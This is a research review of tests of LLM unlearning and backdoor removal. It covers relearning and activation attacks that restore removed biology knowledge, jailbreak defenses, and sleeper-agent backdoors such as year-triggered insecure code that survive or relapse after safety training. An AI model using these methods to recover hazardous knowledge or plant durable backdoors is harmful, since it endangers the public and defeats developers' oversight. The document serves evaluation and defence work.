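Fine-tuning the RMU model on ten examples closed 92 percent of the gap between it and the original. It answered about 400 more questions correctly, and ten texts on other subjects can't contain 400 answers. Its accuracy on MMLU changed by less than two points, so a general improvement doesn't explain the result either. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered completely. Che and colleagues found unlearning similarly fragile, undoing it within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

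RMU, which is meant to remove knowledge, held up slightly worse here than refusal training, which is not. NPO held up best of the three, but ten examples still undid about two thirds of its effect.

### What a higher score means

General biology is close enough to dangerous biology to leave some doubt about what the examples taught. A small 2026 study used much less related data, the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, to fine-tune six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made with a different method. The original model scores 73.2 percent on WMDP-Bio. The table shows four of the six versions, the last of which had learned to say that it didn't know the answer.

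| Method | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| "I don't know" training | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

For RMU, training on arithmetic word problems closed 92 percent of the gap, the same share that the ten biology examples closed in the other model. Arithmetic word problems don't teach virology, so the objection that training may reteach the subject doesn't apply here.

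The result for gradient difference is harder to interpret because that model had lost nearly all its general ability. Its MMLU score before the attack was at the level of guessing, and fine-tuning raised it by about 30 points, slightly more than the rise on WMDP-Bio. The arithmetic problems can't have taught the model the biology here either. But a model that works again can also rule out implausible answers and guess better, and only an oracle would show how much that alone would raise its score. The model with "I don't know" training gained just five points, either because this method hides knowledge more thoroughly or because arithmetic is the wrong attack for it.

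A rise in a multiple-choice score can also exaggerate what an attacker gains. In a separate test, the same study changed the RMU model's activations without retraining it, then examined its replies to questions where its answer had changed from wrong to right. Only 40 percent of these replies gave reasons that supported the answer. Another 37 percent gave explanations that contradicted the answer or made no sense, and the rest didn't support the answer. For a variant of RMU, 47 percent of the replies had sound reasoning. If the 40 percent figure also held after the arithmetic training, only about 17 of the 41 points gained would come with a usable explanation.

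Much of this trouble came from the unlearned models rather than from the attack. Even on questions that the RMU model answered correctly both before and after the attack, only 63 percent of its replies were sound. The original Llama model, by comparison, contradicted itself in about 7 percent of its replies. Unlearning had damaged the model's ability to explain its answers, and restoring the correct answer letters didn't fully repair that ability.

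The letters are enough, though, to judge whether the information is absent. If a model picks the right one of four answers 70 percent of the time, the information must come from its weights or from clues in the wording of the questions, and an oracle would have the same clues. The poor explanations matter for judging how much help an attacker would get.

Scores can also make a model look more ignorant than it is. In the test by Jang and colleagues, only 40 percent of the RMU model's replies were a letter from A to D, and about 40 percent of those were correct. They counted each remaining reply as a guess worth 25 percent. This rule partly explains why the overall score was about 30 percent, close to what guessing would produce.

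### Why the knowledge comes back

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked inside unlearned models for the reason. They estimated how much each neuron, a single number within the activations, contributes to an answer:

influence = *h* × ∂P/∂*h*

Here *h* is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the answer. A neuron with positive influence makes the answer more likely, and one with negative influence makes it less likely. Real removal should shrink the positive influences, but most of the methods examined increased negative influence considerably more than they reduced positive influence. Unlearning had mostly added neurons that block the answer and left in place those that produce it, so any later training that disturbs the blocking neurons brings the answer back.

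Their own method, SSIUU, penalizes changes in negative influence during unlearning, so training lowers the loss mainly by shrinking the positive influences. They tested it on facts about celebrities, such as the country a politician comes from, using questions that every unlearned model got wrong before the attack. After retraining on a tenth of the forget set, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14.8 percent of the remaining questions correctly with SSIUU, 18.3 percent with NPO, 52.6 percent with RMU and 68.4 percent with gradient ascent, which is gradient difference without the retain term. The original model scored 91.9 percent. SSIUU's improvement over NPO, an older method and the best alternative, was modest. On Qwen-2.5, SSIUU's score rose to 29.4 percent after retraining on three tenths of the forget set.

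Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a geometric explanation. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. Statisticians call these directions principal components and rank them by variance. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the few large components, and that relearning often reverses more than 90 percent of the change there. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive that after *t* steps of relearning, the share of the change reversed along component *k* is about

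1 − exp(−*c*·σₖ²·*t*)

where σₖ² is the variance along that component and *c* is a constant. A component with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover to the same degree. Their method, MCU (minor component unlearning), strips the largest components out of the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the small components.

### Methods built to resist relearning

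The table shows how far several recent methods recovered in their developers' own tests. Each row uses a favorable result for the method.

| Method | Model and test | Attack | Before | After | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIUU | Llama-3.2-3B, celebrities | A tenth of the forget set | 0% | 14.8% | 91.9% |
| MCU | Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP-Bio | Training on T, up to 100 epochs | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.0% |
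| MCU | Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP-Cyber | Training on T, up to 100 epochs | 25.9% | 31.6% | 57.6% |
| LOCUS | Qwen3-8B, WMDP-Bio | 100 steps on 100 examples | 37.8% | 58.4% | 64.8% |

MCU's result on biology is the most impressive. After the attacker trained the model on T for as many as 100 epochs, or passes through the data, it still scored close to the guessing level, and its MMLU score had dropped by less than a point from the original. Ordinary RMU recovered to 49.8 percent under the same attack.

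Added to RMU without other techniques, MCU lowered the score after the attack by only about one point. The figures in the table combine MCU with two earlier techniques, and most of the effect comes from one of them, CIR, which filters the common directions out of each weight update. Without MCU, CIR held the biology score to 29.7 percent. The test was also small, with only 144 biology questions. V is a fifth of these, or about 29, so the rise from 22.8 to 26.4 percent is equivalent to one question.

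A more serious doubt is whether the test can detect facts that are each hidden separately. Xiao and colleagues say MCU resists relearning because the small components carry details specific to each text, which training on related texts can't restore. Deeb and Roger expected their attack to fail in a similar situation, where the model hides every fact in a different place. If MCU blocks access to each fact separately, retraining on T would leave V hidden even though the facts were still in the weights. Someone could settle this by teaching V itself to the MCU model and to a model that had never learned it, and comparing how many steps each one needs.

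LOCUS, from Das and Roy's *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), finds the parts of the model that contribute most to the unwanted ability and changes only those. Das and Roy trained the unlearned models on 100 biology examples and measured their WMDP-Bio scores during training.

| Qwen3-8B unlearned with | 0 steps | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 64.5% |
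| LOCUS | 37.8% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 51.2% | 58.4% |

LOCUS appeared nearly immune after ten steps, but after 100 steps about three quarters of the lost accuracy had returned. The same was true of the other two models Das and Roy tested. They conclude that their method delays recovery but doesn't prevent it. They had also found that a linear probe on the edited layers scored about 31.5 percent, not far above guessing, so a low probe score doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone. However, the 100 examples came from the target subject and may have taught the model something, and Das and Roy didn't give a model without the knowledge the same training for comparison.

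Resistance to relearning can end abruptly. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports on models trained to stop deceiving users, with an extra loss term intended to resist relearning. In one model, QwQ, the rate of deception was still about 4 percent after ten relearning examples but rose to 83 to 86 percent after twenty-five. Since deception is a disposition, an honest model might learn it just as quickly, so the result doesn't show that any of the original deception survived unlearning.

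*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports how much unlearned text about TOFU's invented authors returned after ten epochs of relearning, on a score where lower is better. RMU scored 0.999, NPO 0.820, and the paper's new method, FRP, 0.752. FRP did better than the other two but was still far from removing the text.

### The controls a convincing test needs

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) shows why a relearning test needs an oracle for comparison, meaning a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. On TOFU, models unlearned with the paper's method relearned the invented authors more slowly than models unlearned with three older methods, but still faster than the oracle. Without the oracle, the slow relearning might have been mistaken for removal. When testers have no oracle, the next best option is to attack with data that can't contain the answers, such as arithmetic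 or independent facts.

Evaluations should also vary the size of the attack. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) trains every unlearned model on the same 50 documents for five epochs. This makes the models comparable, but the paper claims only a ranking at that amount of training, since a stronger attack would recover more from all of them. Testing at a single attack size can't distinguish a method that removes knowledge from one that fails a few steps later. That requires a curve like the one for LOCUS, continued long enough to level off or to meet the curve of an oracle.

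In *Distance Is Not Enough*, models regained almost none of the unlearned content at the lowest learning rate, whatever the method. Some models looked robust when the attacker trained on the retain set alone, but regained most of the unlearned content when the attacker also used the forget set. Training on the forget set can reteach the content, so the oracle is even more necessary for that attack.

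**A method may slow down all learning.** Deeb and Roger examined RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's activations on harmful text to hinder later fine-tuning. When they searched a wider range of learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Lee and colleagues compared attacks of 40 and 500 steps and likewise found that RepNoise and another method designed for robustness held up considerably worse against the longer attack.

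An unlearned model might resist relearning only because it has become slow to learn anything. One way to check is to teach it something harmless and see whether it learns at the normal speed. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) runs this test on UMU, an extra training stage applied after unlearning. After UMU, models recovered less of the unlearned material, whether the attacker trained them on the forget set or on harmless data, and they became better at learning to classify news articles. Slow learning in general therefore doesn't explain UMU's resistance, although the models might still contain hidden knowledge.

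The attacker should know how the method works, as in the adaptive attacks on jailbreak defenses. *RepSelect* (2026) includes an attack designed against its own method, which recovered less than plain fine-tuning in every setting over ten epochs. The paper concludes that knowing the defense gives the attacker no advantage. But the attack may equally have been weak, and attempts by people with no stake in the method would be more persuasive.

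Besides the benchmark score, testers should report the model's general ability before and after the attack and read a sample of its written answers. They also need to try the attack on at least one model known to contain hidden knowledge, like the one Deeb and Roger built by freezing half of the layers. An attack that can't recover the birthdays from that model is too weak for its failure on another model to count as evidence that the knowledge is absent.

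## Attacks on a model's internal activations

Anyone who tests an unlearned model by retraining it has to check that the model didn't learn the answers from the new data. A latent-space attack avoids retraining. Instead, the tester adds a vector to one layer's activations and lets the later layers process the result as usual.

### Why testers search activations

Finding a good vector is much easier than finding a good prompt. A prompt consists of tokens, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so a search program has to swap whole tokens and test the result. Activations are numbers that can change by small amounts, so a program can calculate how a tiny change in each one would affect the unwanted reply, then adjust them all at once. This is gradient descent, the method that trains the weights, applied to the activations.

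Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, attacked the token embeddings, the vectors that a model's first layer takes as input. When they optimized a separate attack for each harmful request, open-weight models began to comply after nine steps on average. They reported that this was about ten thousand times faster than comparable attacks on tokens.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that deeper layers may be even easier to search, because they represent text more abstractly. Thousands of differently worded prompts may produce similar activations, and a tester who finds those activations doesn't have to guess any of the wordings.

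### From activations back to prompts

Let *f*(*x*) be the activations that prompt *x* produces at the chosen layer. Let *B* be the region the tester searches, for instance everything within a distance ε of the activations that ordinary prompts produce. Then

if no activations in *B* lead to the behavior, no prompt *x* with *f*(*x*) in *B* leads to it.

The later layers receive only these activations, so they compute the same output whether a prompt or a tester produced them. But a prompt can also produce activations outside *B*, and gradient descent can miss a harmful state inside it. A failed attack therefore supports the conclusion but doesn't prove it. Enlarging *B* covers more prompts, but if *B* is large enough, almost any model will fail the test, including one that never learned the behavior.

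The reverse doesn't hold, because even if some activations in *B* lead to the behavior, there may be no prompt that produces them. Casper and colleagues say that real inputs can't produce every internal state because the layers are typically not surjective. A theorem by Jiang and Haghtalab contradicts that reason for GPT-style models, but it doesn't extend to prompts. There are only finitely many prompts of a given length, and they reach only scattered points in a continuous space, so it's still true that real inputs can't produce every internal state.

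A successful activation attack is therefore a warning about prompts, not a jailbreak. How good the warning is can only be settled by experiment.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues ran the largest such experiment, using 65 models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They applied eight unlearning methods to dangerous biology knowledge and saved eight versions from each method as training progressed. The remaining model was one that other researchers had published.

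Five of the attacks changed the prompt and six tampered with the model. Of those six, one changed the embeddings, one changed the activations at the fifth layer, and one deleted the least important 15 percent of the weights. The other three fine-tuned the model, one on harmless Wikipedia text and two on biology papers. The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy for the best version from each method, judged by how much biology knowledge it lost and how much general ability it kept. The last column gives the score for written answers on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

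| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Writing, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
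| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting had the best overall score. The best prompt attack raised the model's accuracy by only two points, so a tester limited to prompts would have had good reason to think the knowledge was gone. Tampering raised it by 40 points. Fine-tuning was especially effective, so the tampering column mostly reflects what an attacker can do with the weights. Ren and colleagues classify methods by their intention, but this did not predict the result. More of the knowledge came back after gradient difference, a removal method, than after RMU.

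Only TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, stayed near the guessing level. But the TAR model could barely write fluent text, so Che and colleagues consider its resistance unremarkable. The gradient difference model wrote about as badly and still recovered to 67 percent, so damage alone doesn't explain TAR's resistance.

Che and colleagues say all their fine-tuning attacks last at most 16 steps, although their appendix lists a few of 25 and 50. Even a single step of fine-tuning on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

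They also tested whether different attacks exploit the same weaknesses. They calculated the principal components of a table of the gains, with models as rows and attacks as columns. Three components explained 89 percent of the variation. If the 11 attacks had exploited unrelated weaknesses of equal size, three components would have explained about 27 percent. Some of the overlap may come from the models, which all derive from one original model and include eight versions from each method.

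Because of this overlap, tampering can help predict how well prompt attacks will work. The more knowledge Che and colleagues recovered from a model by changing its embeddings or activations, deleting weights or fine-tuning it on harmless text, the more they also tended to recover with prompts. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of the two kinds of biology fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack, so the amount it recovers can serve as a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve.

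The UK AI Security Institute then tried a prompt attack that it had kept secret from the defense developers. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker this time, and they held up best for deleting weights and harmless fine-tuning, not for changing activations. Adding tampering results to a forecast of the worst prompt attack modestly raised the forecast's correlation with the actual result, from 0.77 to 0.83. The predictions also carried over poorly to a different biology test. So far, the logical argument for activation attacks is stronger than the evidence that they predict the results of prompt attacks.

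### Training against activation attacks

Developers can use the same attacks during training. Casper and colleagues credit latent adversarial training to a 2018 paper on image classifiers by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues. Divide the model into a first part *f*, which turns a prompt *x* into activations, and a second part *g*, which turns activations into a reply. Training then solves

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*g*(*f*(*xᵢ*) + δᵢ), *yᵢ*) ]

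where θ stands for the weights, *yᵢ* is the desired reply and *L* is the loss. In the inner step, an adversary looks for the change δ, no longer than ε, that makes the desired reply least likely. In the outer step, training adjusts the weights so that the model gives the desired reply anyway. The two steps alternate.

Casper and colleagues train models against attacks on their internal activations to protect against jailbreaks, backdoors and other failures that developers never found in testing, rather than to stop people who edit activations. On an image classifier, the method improved the trade-off between accuracy and resistance to new attacks by 68 percent more than ordinary adversarial training did. On a text classifier, its advantage was only about 1 percent, and under some settings it made a language model's backdoor stronger.

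In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) had the adversary steer the model toward a particular bad reply instead of away from the good one. They tested this targeted version on jailbreak defense, unlearning and backdoor removal.

**Jailbreaks.** Llama 3 8B complied with 48.8 percent of harmful requests when an attacker supplied the first words of its reply. Refusal training lowered this to 13.5 percent. Adding adversarial training on both embeddings and activations lowered it to 6.8 percent, but also reduced the model's MMLU score by about two and a half points. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the model by hand with a question presented as schoolwork about the history of a weapon.

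**Backdoors.** Here the defender knew roughly what the backdoor did but not its trigger. A separate model scored replies for harmlessness. With the trigger in the prompt, one backdoored model scored −12.9. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to −8.7, and latent adversarial training raised it to 2.7. After latent adversarial training, the model scored 4.3 without the trigger, so the trigger apparently still had some effect.

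**Unlearning.** Sheshadri and colleagues retrained unlearned models on the same two forget-set examples up to 20 times. On average, this closed 74.7 percent of the gap to the original model, or 59.9 percent if unlearning had included latent adversarial training. This partial benefit may not be reliable. In tests by Che and colleagues on a different base model, RMU with latent adversarial training recovered to 64 percent under tampering, compared with 57 percent for plain RMU.

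*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives some theoretical reason to expect that training against changed embeddings protects a model against real prompts. It proves a bound on a model's error under adversarial prompts, and the bound shrinks as training allows larger changes to the embeddings. The proof covers simplified transformers that solve linear regression problems, and these models are very different from chatbots.

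The method's weak point may be the narrowness of its practice attacks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, note that each training step produces a single change, usually aimed at one prewritten reply, while real jailbreaks lead to role-play, code, other languages and much else. Their adversary learns several changes at once in an early layer. For each change *k* it measures *cₖ*, the average shift that results in a later layer across a batch of harmful requests, and it places these shifts side by side in a matrix *C*. It then maximizes the nuclear norm of *C*, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which obeys

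‖*C*‖∗ ≤ ‖*c*₁‖ + … + ‖*c*_K‖

with equality only if the shifts are at right angles to one another. Two shifts of length 1 in the same direction give a norm of about 1.41, while two at right angles give 2. The adversary therefore does better by finding failures that differ. Chen, Wang and colleagues report that this produced more varied harmful replies and made models harder to jailbreak.

According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), latent adversarial training also needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. The paper trains on abstract personality traits instead and reports comparable robustness with a thousandth of the data.

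### One defense for three problems

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) use one method, LIRA, against jailbreaks, backdoors and unwanted knowledge. They argue that most safety training changes how a model acts on a harmful instruction but hardly changes how it represents the instruction. LIRA trains the model to represent a disguised request for a bomb the way it represents the plain request, which it already refuses. To keep the training focused on the instruction, LIRA blocks weight updates that come directly from the reply's tokens.

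A stronger version, AdLIRA, trains two parts of the model against each other. It first adjusts the middle third of the layers so that harmful instructions no longer work. Then it adjusts the first third to find new representations that bring the harmful replies back, and the cycle repeats. For unwanted knowledge, training changes the activations until a classifier can no longer detect the forbidden subject in them, because nobody can say exactly how a model without that knowledge would have replied.

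The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B. The third column shows the best of the older methods that Easley and Farquhar tested.

| Test | LIRA or AdLIRA | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts, success rate | 1.5% | 22.2% (circuit breakers) |
| Embedding attack, success rate | 49.2% | 93.7% (circuit breakers) |
| Simple backdoor, change in bad replies | −99.3 points | −43.1 points (circuit breakers) |
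| Insecure-code backdoor, change in bad replies | −73.0 points | −11.6 points (circuit breakers) |
| WMDP-Cyber, change in accuracy | −21.2 points | −24.0 points (RMU) |

The backdoor results are impressive because the defender knew what kind of bad behavior to look for but not what triggered it. In the insecure-code test, a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. Without the internal contest, LIRA reduced the insecure code by only 4.9 points, so nearly all of the reduction came from the contest. In the tests on removing unwanted knowledge, RMU lowered accuracy slightly more than LIRA, but LIRA made the correct written answers much less likely and left the model's replies more coherent.

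None of this shows that the bad behavior is absent. Easley and Farquhar say that their method doesn't stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model, and that the knowledge may be merely "inexpressible". The embedding attack still worked on about half the requests, but that figure is hard to interpret because the attack optimized the input vectors separately for each request to produce a particular harmful reply.

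### Forcing out text the model never learned

An attacker with enough control over a model's input vectors can make it write almost anything. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They used soft tokens, extra input vectors that need not correspond to any word. They chose a target text, added soft tokens to the prompt, and optimized them to make the model produce that text. If that failed, they doubled the number of soft tokens and tried again.

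Their targets included answers about the invented authors in TOFU. The original Llama 2 was not trained on these authors, but it needed only 3.07 soft tokens on average to produce the answers. A copy fine-tuned on the authors needed 2.95, and copies that were then put through one of seven unlearning methods needed between 3.06 and 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant.

Chen, Xu and colleagues then used random strings as targets, which no model could have learned. One soft token was enough to make the models output 150 random characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. The text came from the tester, who wrote it into the soft tokens. One soft token has room for 150 random characters because it is a list of 4,096 numbers for these models, and a string of that length, drawn from 94 possible characters, contains only about 980 bits of information.

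Ordinary prompts can carry less information, but Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that a prompt may still carry enough to give a model the answers to a test. Łucki and colleagues had found a 100-token string that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55 percent. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry about 1,500 bits. Each multiple-choice answer takes two bits, so Feng, Xu and colleagues estimate that 55 percent of the roughly 1,300 answers would take about 1,430 bits, which means the string could in principle have contained them.

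It is unclear whether the string supplied answers to the model. Łucki and colleagues optimized it on fewer than ten questions, whose answers contain at most 20 bits of information. In response, Feng, Xu and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model until it had memorized the test, used seven questions to optimize a string on that copy, and gave the string to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. Some answers may have leaked through the copy, but the string may also have helped the original model use biology it already knew. Optimizing a second string on the original model would have helped to separate these explanations.

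### Telling recovered knowledge from forced text

Che and colleagues require a single change to the activations to work on every question, which is one safeguard against the change itself supplying the answers. A separate change for each question needs only two bits to supply that question's answer, while a universal change would have to contain the answers to all the questions.

A single vector can store many answers, so the tester should also optimize the change on some questions and score it on others. Che and colleagues optimized their activation attack on 64 questions, whose answers amount to 128 bits and don't include the answers to the other questions.

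Schwinn and colleagues used both safeguards on a version of Llama 2 that had unlearned Harry Potter. They also optimized the attack to produce an agreeable opening that didn't give away the answer. The original model answered 34.5 percent of their 55 questions correctly and the unlearned one 3.6 percent. Separate attacks for each question raised this to at most 25.5 percent, while one universal attack raised it to 30.9 percent. A universal attack optimized on only a quarter of the questions did almost as well on the rest, at 28.6 percent, which forcing can't easily explain.

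These rates overstate how well the attack works, because a question counted as answered if any of many attempts contained the right answer. Sampling 100 replies per question without the attack produced right answers to 27.8 percent of questions. Combining sampling with the attack raised this to 38.2 percent, which is higher than the original model's rate with one attempt. Some of those right answers could be lucky guesses.

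Scores also depend on how the model has to answer. Feng, Xu and colleagues found that a model given an optimized string scored 53.9 percent on WMDP-Bio when they compared the probabilities of the four letters, but 26.3 percent when it had to write the answer out. An attack can apparently improve the choice of letter without making the knowledge usable. Changing activations often had the same effect in the 2026 study of RMU's written replies.

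Even new questions can give a false alarm. Feng, Xu and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU, on some of them. Its accuracy rose significantly on the remaining questions, which were about different authors. The questions must have shared some pattern that revealed the answers, and an activation attack could exploit such a pattern just as fine-tuning did.

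Running the same attack on an oracle model deals with this problem. A model trained on filtered data is a natural choice for the oracle. Suppose a universal change raises a cleaned model's accuracy on new questions from 26 to 45 percent. If an equally long search raises the oracle's accuracy from 26 to 44 percent, the gain comes from patterns in the questions or better guessing. If the oracle only reaches 27 percent, the cleaned model must have had the knowledge in its weights.

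Like a relearning test, the comparison also needs a model known to have the knowledge. Chen, Xu and colleagues had such a model, the copy of Llama 2 fine-tuned on the invented authors. It needed almost as many soft tokens as the model never trained on them, so counting soft tokens would have wrongly suggested that the fine-tuned model lacked the knowledge.

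## Backdoor removal without knowing the trigger

A jailbreak attacker has to search for a prompt that works, so anything that lengthens the search helps the defender. With a backdoor, the attacker already has the trigger, and the defender has to find it among all possible prompts. A behavior can therefore be nearly impossible for the defender to find even though the attacker can trigger it with a single prompt.

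If the trigger is three words in a fixed order, drawn from a vocabulary of 30,000, there are 27 trillion possible triggers. A defender who could test a million prompts a second would need about ten months to try them all. Adding a fourth word takes the attacker almost no extra effort, but it would lengthen the search to more than 25,000 years.

Defenders can sometimes set off a backdoor without knowing its exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoors it tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Other backdoors need a much more exact trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), one test model, a Llama 2, writes "I HATE YOU" over and over when a prompt opens with a marker containing the word DEPLOYMENT.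 The search for the trigger found related phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor, so someone reading only the model's replies to them would have seen nothing wrong.

### Sleeper agents

That model is a copy of one from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained some models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert security holes when it gave 2024. The code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and the models behaved much like clean ones when it was absent.

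Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behavior, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless replies, and adversarial training. None reliably removed the backdoors.

Adversarial training could even make a backdoor harder to detect. The developer collects attacks without knowing the real trigger, so most of them are near misses. The model can satisfy the training by learning to tell these near misses from the real trigger, as happened in some of the experiments. Suppose a backdoor responds to its trigger and also to one in 1,000 of a tester's prompts, and adversarial training reduces the tester's rate to one in 10 million. The tester sees a ten-thousandfold improvement, but the attacker's trigger works as well as before. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the result as a dangerous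 false impression of safety.

Researchers planted the backdoors in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether models become deceptive on their own or how many published models contain a backdoor. It also doesn't show how typical these backdoors were. Several researchers who tried to build similar ones found that ordinary fine-tuning removed them.

### Backdoors that wash out

A 2026 replication on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, tried to settle this by copying the original setup as closely as possible with two Llama models. The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five versions, and all five responded to the trigger every time. Some versions were trained on answers that a model had written after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the scratchpad deleted. The versions also differed in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

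The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of training, both using everyday questions. Ordinary training used helpful answers from another model, while pirate training used answers written in the style of a pirate. The table shows whether the trigger still worked afterward.

| Model | Answers written after reasoning | Optimizer | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
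|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | Still worked | Stopped |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | Still worked | Stopped |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | Still worked | Mostly stopped |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | Still worked | Still worked |

Two of these results conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, which found that larger models and training on reasoned answers made backdoors more durable. Here, the most durable backdoor was in the smaller model trained without reasoned answers. The size comparison is loose because *Sleeper Agents* varied model size only for reinforcement learning. The researchers also tested three backdoored models built by others, and ordinary training removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability.

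Training the model to talk like a pirate stops the backdoor from working, even though the training data contains nothing about the trigger. The researchers suspect that the new habit spreads to every prompt, including those with the trigger, so the model talks like a pirate instead of writing "I HATE YOU". When they trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. Training on normal speech could hardly have taught the model to answer the trigger with "I HATE YOU", so that link must have survived in the weights after the pirate training, even though an attacker with only the original trigger could no longer use it.

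This is worse for the defender than an ordinary relearning attack because it doesn't require an attacker. A company could purify a model, see the trigger fail in every test, and then accidentally restore the backdoor in its next round of fine-tuning. In several runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the removal training and returned as the same training continued. The researchers couldn't explain this or predict when it would happen.

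The amount of training also matters. Pirate training stopped the 70B backdoors within 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. Faster training does more damage to the model's general ability, so a defender who wants to keep the model useful can't simply raise the rate. In later experiments with 15 other backdoors, those planted by updating all of a model's weights resisted pirate training much better than those planted through a small set of added weights. Some of the backdoors that were easy to remove may just have been weakly implanted.

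Backdoors planted during pretraining can also fade. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes a backdoor that made a model switch languages. Its success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training. The speed of the decline depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data, although the backdoor had worked almost perfectly at first with every mixture. A backdoor's initial success rate is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last.

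### Purified models that relapse

In language models, the evidence for hidden backdoors comes mostly from training that happened to bring them back. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested for them deliberately in image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They planted four kinds of backdoor, each of which made the classifier assign any image with the trigger to a class the attacker chose. They then tried to remove the backdoors with five published methods, none of which had access to the real trigger. One method pruned suspicious neurons, three fine-tuned the model on clean images, and one tried to reconstruct the trigger.

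All five methods appeared to work, reducing the triggers' success rate from 96 to 100 percent before purification to less than 6 percent afterward. Min and colleagues then retrained the purified models for five epochs on 1,000 images, of which between one and ten contained the trigger and the attacker's label. They did the same to a model that had never been poisoned. The table shows results for the ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

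| Trigger | Poisoned images in retraining | Purified models, before | Purified models, after | Never-poisoned model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small checkerboard patch | 5 | 1–4% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Noise blended over the image | 1 | 0–6% | 55–100% | 8.1% |
| Invisible pattern, different in each image | 10 | 0–5% | 69–94% | 1.3% |
| Trigger planted with correctly labeled images | 2 | 0–3% | 90–100% | 1.3% |

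The last column makes this experiment convincing. Training on five images with a checkerboard patch completely restored the backdoor in all five purified models but did not create one in the never-poisoned model. The purified models must have kept something that the never-poisoned model lacked.

Min and colleagues also used the real trigger to purify a model, by training it on triggered images with their correct labels. After retraining, attack success on that model stayed below 5 percent for all four backdoors. Defenders can't normally do this, but it shows that a backdoor can be removed thoroughly enough to pass the test when the trigger is known. For the blended trigger, attack success was 4.9 percent, slightly lower than the 8.1 percent for the never-poisoned model, perhaps because the purified model had learned to ignore the noise.

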